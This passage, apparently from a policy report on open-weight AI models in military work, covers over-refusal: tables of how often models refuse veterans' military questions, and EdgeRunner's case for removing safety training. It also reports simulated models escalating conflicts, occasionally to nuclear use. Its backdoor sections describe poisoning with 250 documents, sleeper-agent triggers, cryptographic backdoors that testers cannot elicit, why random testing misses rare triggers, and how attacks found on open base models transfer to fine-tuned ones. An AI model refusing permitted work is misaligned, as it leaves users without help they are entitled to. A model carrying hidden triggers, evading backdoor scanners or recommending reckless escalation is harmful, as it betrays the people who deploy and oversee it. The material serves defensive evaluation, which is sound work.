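One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. For that model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If the attack had required 0.1%, the attacker would have had to supply about 600 times as much poisoned text.

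Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as a clean one, so a buyer who relied on benchmark scores would not have noticed the poisoning. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

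It is less clear whether an outsider could do this to a finished product. After the first stage of training, developers train a model further to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted earlier would survive a realistic version of that process, though in a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Their largest model is also far smaller than Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, and making a model produce gibberish is simpler than making it sabotage code in chosen circumstances.

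*Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some evidence that more complex backdoors can last. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. But the researchers had a developer's full control of the training, which someone who posts documents on the web would lack.

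### How often random testing misses a trigger

The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to send the model many varied prompts and check the answers. If the backdoor's trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that it appears in none of *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, testers who send 100,000 prompts would miss it about 90% of the time (0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

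| How often the trigger occurs | Chance of missing it with 10,000 prompts | With 100,000 | With 1 million | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt in 1,000 | 0.005% | Almost zero | Almost zero | 3,000 |
| One in 100,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 300,000 |
| One in 1 million | 99% | 90% | 37% | 3 million |
| One in 1 billion | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 3 billion |

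The true odds of detection are worse, because the trigger may not work every time and testers may not recognise the bad behaviour when it does. Suppose the one-in-a-million trigger works half the time and an automated judge flags nine bad answers in ten. Each prompt then has a 0.45-in-a-million chance of exposing the backdoor, and a test of 100,000 prompts would miss it about 96% of the time.

If the same model were in service with 75,000 users, as many as the Army's CamoGPT has, and each sent 20 prompts a day, a trigger found in one in a million prompts would come up by accident once or twice a day. A competent saboteur would choose a much rarer trigger. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 8 quadrillion possible three-token sequences, and trying them one at a time at 10,000 per second would take about 25,000 years. The saboteur already knows the sequence and can put it in a document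 whenever it is useful.

Random testing is therefore good at finding common faults, including the kind CrowdStrike found, but bad at finding deliberate ones. Testers can improve their chances of finding these by concentrating on likely triggers, such as dates, unit names and foreign-language phrases, but they still have to guess which trigger the saboteur chose.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

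More computing power might not make every backdoor detectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no test that finishes in a feasible time can tell a model with certain backdoors from a clean one more than negligibly better than by guessing.

Their most general result applies to testers who can only put inputs into a model and read its outputs. It uses digital signatures, which computers use to check that a software update comes from its maker. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can verify one. The saboteur adds a verification step to the model. If part of the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the saboteur's chosen output, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. To find an input that activates the backdoor, testers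 would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The method works for any model, but an engineer who examined the architecture could spot the extra step, as The Next Web (2022) explains.

In another result, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a saboteur can hide a backdoor even from testers who have full access to the model, including its weights, architecture and training data. The proof covers only certain methods in which a program generates random features of the data and then learns how to combine them. The saboteur uses the prescribed data and training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. Testers who lack the saboteur's secret cannot distinguish the altered numbers from random ones, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

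Developers don't train language models that way, so the result does not prove that a downloaded model could hide a backdoor from someone who studies its weights. It also does not imply that a backdoor made with 250 poisoned documents is hard to detect. But in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks into a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. Testers could not trigger the backdoor even with full access to the weights.

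Such constructions require control over the model itself. The developer can add a signature check, and so can anyone who alters the weights before the buyer gets them, but a stranger who posts documents on the web cannot. Even after thorough testing, the buyer therefore has to decide how far to trust those who had control of the model. Comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published would reveal tampering in transit, but not a backdoor that the developer put in.

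### Searching inside the model

Less sophisticated backdoors leave traces, and *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a February 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that looks for them. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tests which fragments cause unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations and output probabilities, and tries to reconstruct the trigger from those fragments. Testers don't need to know the trigger or its effect in advance.

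The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It performed far better than random prompting. But zero alarms in 13 models is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 20%, which would be a nuisance to an agency that screens hundreds of derivatives. The scanner is also less reliable when the backdoor has no fixed output, such as one that makes the model write various kinds of flawed code. The researchers tested models with up to 14 billion weights. A saboteur who knows how the scanner works could try to avoid the traces it looks for.

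Another approach is to monitor the model while it works. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal calculations of their own sleeper-agent models, and it predicted with high accuracy when a model was about to misbehave. An agency could run such a monitor on every prompt without first having to find the trigger. However, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and one that someone else planted differently might not produce the same signal.

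An agency may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025) that this is possible when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a nearly linear relationship. The proof does not cover summarising an intelligence report. An agency can instead train the model further on clean data, which may weaken the backdoor, but the sleeper-agent experiments are a reason not to rely on this.

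Both the scanner and the monitor need access to the model's internals, so the customer of a closed service would have to ask the vendor to run them and trust the vendor's report.

### Attacking a secret system through its public base

Access to the weights also helps attackers. A foreign intelligence service looking for prompts that make a public base model behave harmfully can use the weights to calculate which changes in wording bring it closer to success, and it can make millions of attempts with no vendor monitoring them.

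The service may already know which model to study. EdgeRunner's military assistant is publicly known to use gpt-oss-20b, Meta has announced that special operations forces use Llama, and an Army engineer has named the developers of CamoGPT's models.

An attack found on the base model could often work on the agency's fine-tuned version, though it may not. CAISI and its partners analysed the results of the public hijacking competition and found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones. Certain families of attack also carried over between scenarios and models. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers can even use open models to prepare attacks on closed ones, when strings of text they had optimised on open models got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. An attacker who has the target's exact base weights still has a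 better starting point than one attacking a closed model.

The foreign service could succeed even if few of its attacks on the base model still work on the derivative. Suppose it finds 40 attacks, and each has an independent 5% chance of working on the derivative. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The service would not know which ones work, so it would have to plant all 40 where the agency might collect them, which increases the risk that an analyst notices.

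Before it installs the system, the agency can estimate the survival rate itself by developing attacks on the public base model, as an adversary would, and measuring the share that still work on the derivative. This is more realistic than testing with a list of old public attacks. Keeping the derivative's weights secret also helps, because an adversary who stole them would no longer have to guess which attacks work on it.

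If many agencies build on the same base model, one successful attack may threaten them all. An agency could have a model from a different developer check important summaries, so that an attack would have to work on both models. The second model adds less protection if it was trained on the first one's outputs, because it can pick up the same biases, as the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers did.

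### The case for keeping commercial models out of targeting

Some critics think better testing cannot make these models suitable for the most dangerous military work. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made this argument in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Their argument covers both open-weight and closed commercial foundation models, which are general-purpose models that companies train on vast amounts of data and customers then adapt.

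Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that the debate about AI and national security has concentrated on whether models might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and has neglected what armed forces already do with AI, such as surveillance and target selection, where errors can kill civilians. Commercial models are trained on personal information, which can help users identify or track people, and no method reliably prevents this use. Adversaries can obtain the same models. Because the training data come largely from public sources that outsiders can tamper with, building a military system on such a model also gives enemies new ways to attack it. They conclude that commercial models, and the personal data in them, may need to be kept separate from military systems.

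The poisoning study strengthened their case a year later by showing how little tampering might be needed. A common reply is that closed models have the same problem and are harder for buyers to inspect. The Pentagon's lawyers argued in the Anthropic case that a vendor might poison a future version of Claude. Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo using only poisoned fine-tuning data, and an ordinary customer could not have scanned the model's weights.

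If an agency is going to use either open weights or a closed service, the reply is a good reason to prefer open weights. It doesn't answer Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, who object to both. Their proposal implies building military models from data that the armed forces control, and whether that is practical depends on the task. A model that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs can learn from images that military staff have collected and checked. Checking a million training items at a minute each would take one person about eight years, or a team of 16 about six months.

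A language model needs far more training data. The 13-billion-weight model in the poisoning study, which is small by current standards, learned from 260 billion tokens, or about 150 million documents as long as the poisoned ones. At a minute per document, one person would need more than 1,200 working years to check them. The Army's CamoGPT team of about eight people could never have checked that much text, so for general office work the realistic alternative to a commercial model is usually to go without a language model.

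The remaining risk may be acceptable for that kind of work, because an analyst who compares a summary with the original report has a chance of catching an omission. In targeting, there may be little time to check, and an enemy who had planted a trigger could save it for a strike where a wrong answer would matter most.

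## Adapting a model to military work and running it on an isolated network

Once an agency has accepted a model's risks for a particular kind of work, it has to turn the downloaded file into a tool staff can use every day. On an isolated network, the agency's own staff and contractors do nearly all of this work, from choosing the tasks to deleting the last copy of the model. EdgeRunner AI, the start-up that fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b for military use in 2025, has written one of the most detailed public accounts of adapting an open-weight model.

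### Choosing the tasks

The best early tasks let a user check the answer quickly and do little harm if the answer is wrong, such as finding the right paragraph in a maintenance manual. Before training anything, the agency should collect real requests and have experienced staff write the correct answers. If the staff cannot agree on the answers, nobody can tell whether the model works.

The agency may not need to fine-tune. The Army's CamoGPT hosts published models as they are, and a search system that supplies documents with each question can provide much of the information a model lacks. Fine-tuning is more useful when the model has to answer questions on a subject without looking it up. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) points out that in wartime an enemy may destroy the data centre or the network connecting it to the user. That is a good reason to put a model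 on a soldier's laptop, but it doesn't show which tasks the model can handle.

Pressure from senior leaders can distort the choice of task. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued in January, Hegseth ordered a budget review of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Future funding for AI projects will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. A commander who fears such a review may choose a task because it shows off AI. Usage figures could then be high even though staff redo the work by hand.

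### Turning manuals into training data

EdgeRunner made its 1.6 million training records from military documents and websites in three stages. A language model summarised each document. A second model received the summary and one piece of the document at a time, and wrote several question-and-answer pairs about that piece. A third model graded each pair, fixed small faults such as formatting errors, and discarded the bad pairs.

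This process is cheap enough to use on whole libraries, but it relies on one model to catch another's mistakes. If the second model misreads a table and the third doesn't flag the error, the fine-tuned model may learn the wrong dose of a drug. An outdated manual can cause the same problem even if every stage works correctly. Both faults produce answers that are fluent and specific but wrong, and users will catch them only if they know the subject or check the current manual.

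Training can also harm the model if each step changes the weights too much. EdgeRunner did more than 40 full training runs to find good settings. Two runs differed only in step size, and the model trained with steps ten times as large made more than four times as many errors on infantry questions and twice as many on general military ones.

Teaching a model new skills can damage old ones, so EdgeRunner compared its model with the original gpt-oss-20b on six public tests of subjects such as science and mathematics. It ran each test at three settings for how long the model reasons before answering. Only one of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant decline, in school mathematics at the lowest setting, and chance alone would produce about one.

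### EdgeRunner's model against GPT-5

EdgeRunner also created four military tests. It generated three with a modified version of the process that had produced its training data, and three Army officers checked the questions. A former Army cyber specialist wrote the fourth, on cyber operations, without AI assistance. Another language model graded the answers.

The table shows how many more or fewer errors the EdgeRunner model made than GPT-5, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, at the same reasoning setting. The percentages come from the relative error rates that FitzGerald and colleagues published. Differences not marked "significant" could easily be due to chance.

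| Test | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 5% fewer | 27% fewer | 35% fewer (significant) |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 8% fewer | 32% more | 69% more (significant) |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 24% more | 39% more | 9% fewer |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% more (significant) | 5% fewer (significant) | 5% fewer (significant) |

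EdgeRunner says its model matches GPT-5 on military tasks, which is generous. The model won three of the 12 comparisons, lost two and tied seven, but some of the ties reflect the small size of the tests. For example, 39% more errors on the cyber test counted as a tie. Its clearest loss was in combat medicine, where a wrong answer could kill someone.

All three wins came on tests that EdgeRunner had generated with its own process. The company removed questions that closely matched its training data, but its model had still been trained on questions of the same kind, and GPT-5 presumably had not. The company also published only relative error rates for these tests. Five per cent fewer errors could mean an error rate of 9.5% instead of 10%, or 47.5% instead of 50%.

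EdgeRunner keeps the tests private for national security reasons, but US military personnel and civil servants can ask to audit them. An agency considering the model should request an audit and also run its own test in which both models can consult the relevant manual. This would be closer to how soldiers would use the model, because EdgeRunner's product can already search and cite documents.

### Why models refuse soldiers' questions

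Developers train models on examples of requests to refuse, many of which concern weapons, violence or terrorism, so a model may refuse a military question that it could answer. A soldier who asks how insurgents hide roadside bombs may use the same words as an insurgent, and the model cannot check who is asking. Refusing both may be sensible for a public chatbot, but it prevents a bomb disposal team from using the model for such questions.

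*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse military questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions of the kind soldiers commonly ask and a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put them to 31 general-purpose models and three of EdgeRunner's own. The table shows some of the results. The percentages do not add up to 100 because some models evaded the question, lacked the information or returned a blank response.

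| Model | Weights | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium, based on Mistral Small 3.2 | Derivative of an open model | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 54.3% | 42.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | Open | 24.7% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 4.2% | 95.2% |
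| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, based on gpt-oss-20b | Derivative of an open model | 3.0% | 96.7% |

Training EdgeRunner 20B on 1.6 million military records improved its knowledge of military subjects, but it still refused questions about sensitive ones almost exactly as often as its base model. Refusal rates depended far more on the choice of base model, and open models were at both ends of the range. DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions of any general-purpose model, but US military units cannot use it.

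These rates do not apply to military work in general, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test that covers subjects such as rules of engagement and the treatment of detainees, produced far fewer refusals, with DeepSeek R1 refusing 1.3% of its questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku 1.1%. The refusals tended to occur on questions with serious consequences, such as when troops may open fire. An agency should therefore measure how many of its own staff's requests a model refuses, and check which ones.

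Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing requests, though this usually weakens its other abilities. When EdgeRunner altered its 20B model to refuse less, the share of the veterans' questions the model answered rose from 3% to 69.5%, while its scores on other military tests fell by 2% on average. In a version that answered 93%, those scores fell by 14%. The losses also varied by subject. In a version that answered about 80%, scores on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16%, but scores on one of the medical tests were unaffected. The researchers found no clear pattern in the new errors, so a team that tests only a few subjects could easily miss them.

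FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that the lasting solution is to build military models without this safety training. EdgeRunner sells military models, so it would benefit if armed forces agreed, but its measurements support the case against relying on a quick alteration. The researchers would keep protections that don't hinder missions, such as those against revealing personal information. Because the veterans' questions were all legitimate, the test doesn't show whether the altered model would help someone plan an attack on civilians. The agency needs a separate test for requests that the model should still refuse.

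### Advice in a simulated crisis

A model that answers every question can still give reckless advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models act as the leaders of eight fictional countries. On each simulated day, every country chose from a list of actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including the open-weight Llama 2, escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

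Those models are now obsolete, and later work suggests that the behaviour depends partly on how people set up the system. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical measures to an earlier wargame and found that escalation fell substantially. It concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. If simple measures can make a model more cautious, a careless or aggressive set-up might make it less so. Neither simulation shows what would happen in a real crisis, where a model would advise officials who have their own information, argue with each other and fear the consequences. They might ignore bad advice, or trust it because they were short of time. The models may also have acted as they did because they recognised the scenario as a game and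 imitated war stories in their training data.

Such simulations are more useful for comparing systems. An agency that plans to use a model for staff exercises can run the same scenario many times with the original model, its own derivative and each new version. If the derivative recommends force much more often than the original, the agency should find out why before planners use it.

### When the weights become secret

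An intelligence agency might want to fine-tune a model on its own secret reports. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, an Army programme manager, outlines how this could work. Engineers first train the model on unclassified military material, then move it to an air-gapped system and train it on classified files. Analysts with security clearances then correct and rank its answers. The fine-tuned model keeps most of what the base model learned from the public web, including any errors or backdoors, so Stackpole is too optimistic when he argues that with carefully chosen data it "only knows what we want it to know".

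US rules on derivative classification require anyone who includes classified information in a new document to give that document the same classification. Fine-tuning can store passages of the training text in a model's weights, and a user may be able to extract them with the right question. According to *Securing Sensitive AI*, a guide by the contractor Everforth ECS, a model trained on sensitive data therefore inherits the data's classification. An attacker who can only query the model might still work out whether a particular satellite image was in the training data, which could reveal what the satellite can see.

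A model takes the classification of the most sensitive item in its training data. If engineers add one top-secret report to 10,000 secret ones, they should treat the whole model as top secret and move it to a network approved for that level. Since they cannot simply cut the report out of the weights, removing it later means returning to a copy saved before they added it and repeating the training without it. They should therefore save a copy before each training stage.

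The agency also can no longer freely share the adapted model with an ally, a university or an uncleared contractor, even though anyone can download the base model. Before sharing it with an ally, the agency has to establish that the ally may see everything in the training data. Even a model trained only on public documents may need protection, because a collection of documents can reveal more than each does separately. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend strong security for military models of this kind.

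A derivative of gpt-oss-20b would fit on a memory stick. Its theft would be serious because the thief could question the model indefinitely without anyone noticing. The thief could also compare it with the public base model to see which weights the agency had changed, although recovering text from those changes would be difficult. RAND, a research organisation, has warned that if AI advances rapidly, protecting weights from capable attackers will require far more investment in security than developers are on course to make.

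Training a model on classified data also conflicts with the rule that people should see only the secrets they need for their work. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs a company that prepares documents for AI systems, imagines an analyst who works on Iraq asking a model for the real names of agents in Asia. If the model had learned those names in training, it might reveal them even though the analyst is not allowed to read the original files.

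Many agencies keep secret documents in a searchable library rather than training the model on them, so its weights do not change and it learns no secrets. When an analyst asks a question, the software searches only the documents that the analyst may read and passes the relevant ones to the model. The system fails if someone has given a document the wrong access label, and the first sign may be an answer that cites a report the user was not allowed to see.

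The Pentagon is considering training AI models on classified data. Models can currently read such data but do not learn from it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The companies would train copies of their models in accredited data centres, and the department would keep ownership of the data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, sees a risk if the whole department shares one such model. Training a separate model for each group of users would reduce that risk, but the department would have many models to test and update.

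### Security approval and installation

A finished model needs security approval before staff can use it. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), the agency obtains an authorisation for the server or cloud system that hosts the model. The model gets a separate assessment, and the team adds the results to the host system's file, along with a list of software components where one applies.

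If a scan finds a serious flaw in the host system, administrators fix it and the team retests the model, because the fix may have affected how the model runs. If they cannot fix the flaw, the authorising official can reject the system or accept the risk in writing. The guide does not set standards for how well a model should perform, so a system can pass its security review and still give poor medical advice. The official should therefore ask for the accuracy, refusal and backdoor tests as well as the security scans.

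The team has to test the exact file it will install. EdgeRunner, for instance, trained its model at 16-bit precision and then rounded most of the weights to about four bits so the model would run on small machines. Rounding can change a model's answers, so the smaller file may fail a test that the larger one passed.

Hardware that is too slow will also put people off. EdgeRunner measured gpt-oss-20b on a MacBook Air with an M3 chip, where it processed 365 tokens of input per second and generated 23 tokens of output per second. At those speeds, a user would wait about 27 seconds for the first word of a response to a 10,000-token report, and a 500-token summary would take another 22 seconds. That wait would be tolerable for one report but not for a hundred. A desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 5090, a powerful graphics card, processed input 30 times as fast.

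### Logging without a vendor

The vendor of an ordinary online service can look for misuse across all its customers. If criminals find a new way around its safeguards, the vendor may notice the pattern and block it for everyone. It cannot monitor use on an isolated network, whether the model is open or closed. The agency has to detect problems itself, such as an employee asking the model for colleagues' medical records or a hidden instruction in a foreign document, without knowing what has happened elsewhere.

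To investigate such cases, the agency needs a record of who asked what, which documents the software retrieved, what the model answered and which version was running. Without the version number, investigators may be unable to reproduce a faulty answer after an update. But the logs are a valuable target, because they show what an intelligence agency is interested in. German reports that secure systems often delete questions and answers at the end of a session. Deletion reduces the harm from a leak but also removes evidence of misuse. One compromise is to keep the full logs for a limited time on a separate system that ordinary administrators cannot read.

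Someone also has to read the logs, because a sudden rise in refusals, blank answers or repeated questions can be the first sign of a fault. A fall in use may mean that staff have stopped trusting the model. Inaccurate answers are harder to detect because users may accept them, so reviewers should regularly check a random sample of answers against the original documents.

If the reviewers find a fault, no vendor can correct it remotely. The quickest remedy is often to return to the previous version or block the affected task. A lasting fix may require new weights. An engineer then has to carry them across the air gap, and the team has to repeat its tests.

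### Thirty days from release to use

The Department of War strategy calls for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" and makes this a main criterion for buying models. It tells leaders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as intended. A new board meets monthly to remove obstacles and can waive any requirement not in a statute. The strategy also calls for parts of the department to accept each other's security approvals more readily, which might have prevented the Army from blocking the Air Force's NIPRGPT.

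ChatGPT opened on GenAI.mil nearly seven months after the department announced it, which shows how ambitious 30 days is. In June, OpenAI still expected the service to open in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. It opened on 31 August. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes months of security testing before the launch. Later versions may arrive faster, since this was a new product on the platform. But it was also for unclassified work, where updates do not have to cross an air gap.

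An agency can start testing a new open-weight model on the day of release without negotiating with a vendor, but it may have to repeat the fine-tuning. EdgeRunner published its results in October 2025, more than two months after OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b. Some of that time went into research the company would not need to repeat, though a different base model might need different settings.

If an agency takes *D* months to put a newly released model into service and replaces it every *T* months, the model in use will be *D* + *T*/2 months old on average. That average is six weeks for an agency that meets the 30-day target and updates every month, and a year for one that takes six months and updates once a year.

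There are good reasons to update quickly. A newer model may be more capable and more resistant to hidden instructions, and adversaries have had less time to study its weights. But an update can undo earlier work. If a team replaced Llama 4 Scout with gpt-oss-20b, the share of the veterans' questions that its system answered would fall from 54% to 3%. Thirty days may be enough to rerun automated tests and find such a change, but it is probably too short for a thorough search for backdoors. A sensible agency would therefore give new models to low-risk users first and keep the old version available.

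### Retiring a model

Removing a model that people rely on can take longer than installing it. Vincent reported that more than six months after Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Pentagon was still moving the last tenth of its classified work to other models. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model could have fallen behind its rivals. An agency that runs open-weight models can make the same mistake if it builds all its software around one base model.

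Users also have to learn how the new model fails. Kahn, who researches people's tendency to rely too much on machines, told Scientific American that this risk may be slightly higher early in a change. Staff who know Claude's typical mistakes will keep looking for those while its replacement makes different ones. The most experienced users may have the most trouble, since they have built the most elaborate workarounds for the old model. Running both models on the same requests for a few weeks would show staff where the answers differ.

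No vendor will switch off an old open-weight model, so forgotten copies can stay in use for years without fixes. The agency should keep a list of every copy, including backups and laptops, and name someone to delete them. If an adapted model contains classified information, staff have to destroy its copies as carefully as classified documents. They may also need to keep one sealed copy with its logs, so investigators can reconstruct the output an officer received from the model before a disputed decision.

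## Estimating what open release gives to adversaries

Rivals and criminals keep their copies of an open-weight model even if an agency deletes its own. How much those copies help them depends on what else they could use. The release adds little if a search engine, a closed chatbot or another country's open model would do nearly as well.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

The harm that a release does add is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the estimate into six steps, which they adapted from computer security:

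1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with older tools or with closed models.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added harm, including with the help of AI.
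6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete. A study might show, for example, that a model accurately describes a dangerous pathogen, but not whether the same facts are already on the internet.

Their own estimates varied with the threat. They judged that open image models had added considerably to the risk of fake sexual pictures of real people, because older tools took more skill. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. In 2024 they knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model for this, attackers already had other tools, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. In judging this risk low, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more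 capable models would not dramatically favour attackers.

The framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its harms, and it cannot cover unforeseen dangers. The table applies it to two kinds of adversary.

| Step | A rival military | Criminals who break into networks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Intelligence analysis, planning and cyber attack, with a large budget and expert staff | Theft and extortion, often with little money or skill |
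| Existing risk | It has its own models and its own hackers | They use stolen passwords and ready-made tools, and closed models until the vendor bans them |
| Existing defences | Secrecy, network security and export controls on chips | Software updates, monitoring, police work and vendors' account bans |
| What an open model might add | Little, if domestic models are as good | Skills they could not afford to hire, with no vendor watching |
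| Ease of defence | Its own use is hard to prevent, but targets can protect their networks | Prompt updates would stop many attacks |
| Main uncertainty | Which models its secret networks run | How many attacks used AI, and whether the attackers needed the weights |

### ChatBIT, a Chinese military model based on Llama

The best-known case of a rival military using an American open-weight model is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had described it in a paper that June. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. They had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama to process intelligence and answer questions that arise in military operations. They claimed it did better than some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether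 anyone in the PLA was using ChatBIT.

Meta called the use unauthorised and argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, pointed out that the researchers had used only about 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount compared with the trillions of tokens used in a language model's original training.

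Pineau's point is less reassuring than it sounds, because fine-tuning needs little data when the base model already has most of the ability, and Meta had supplied the base model. The argument about alternatives is stronger. Alibaba and other Chinese companies had published models of similar size by mid-2024, so the researchers could probably have built much the same system without Meta. ChatBIT therefore shows that Meta's ban did not stop PLA researchers, but it does not show that Llama gave them an ability they would otherwise have lacked.

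### What Chinese tenders and patents show

PLA interest seems to have moved to Chinese models after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. In *Artificial Eyes* (2025), the threat intelligence company Recorded Future examined patents and procurement records and judged that the PLA had quickly taken up DeepSeek's models, probably for intelligence work, and had adapted both foreign and domestic models. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen. It also described a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that was said to be powered by DeepSeek's technology.

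Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied larger sets of records. A 2025 report analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded by Chinese buyers in 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. These records show what the PLA wanted and who supplied it, but nearly all of them predate R1, so they contain little evidence of its use.

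A tender shows that a unit publicly sought a system, but the unit may never have chosen a supplier, and the supplier may never have delivered a working system. By the standard applied earlier to American systems, a tender would count as "announced" and an award notice as "contracted", but neither would show that a system is installed or that soldiers rely on it. A patent is even weaker evidence, because an inventor can apply for one without building anything. Officials and inventors may also mention DeepSeek because it is fashionable.

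The records could also understate use. The PLA does not advertise its most secret purchases, and a unit that downloads free weights may not need a tender.

Which model PLA tenders request matters more for estimating marginal risk than how many tenders there are. If PLA units ask for DeepSeek by name, they have a domestic substitute for Llama and its American successors. They also have good reason to prefer it, since the PLA would worry about backdoors in an American model much as the Pentagon worries about them in Chinese ones.

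### Distillation, the route through closed models

Chinese developers have also gained from American models with unpublished weights, by distilling them. In the September advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, not a supplement to it.

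According to the advisory, the companies buy access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They spread the work over many accounts and cloud providers, and their software switches to another route when a vendor blocks one. They also check the quality of the answers, partly to detect countermeasures. Moonshot reportedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

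The advisory says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model came out until later in 2025. It links this work to R1 and V3, whose first versions were already public by then. The mistake may only concern the dates, but it is a reason not to treat the list of models as precise.

The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage, and to share what they find. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That could harm an innocent customer, who could not tell that the answers had become worse.

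If the accusation is broadly right, keeping a model closed delays the spread of its abilities but does not prevent it. An estimate of marginal risk should therefore compare an open release with a closed model that rivals can partly copy through distillation, rather than one they cannot copy at all. Open release still gives rivals much more, because a distiller gets only some of the model's abilities, has to pay for each answer and may lose access at any time.

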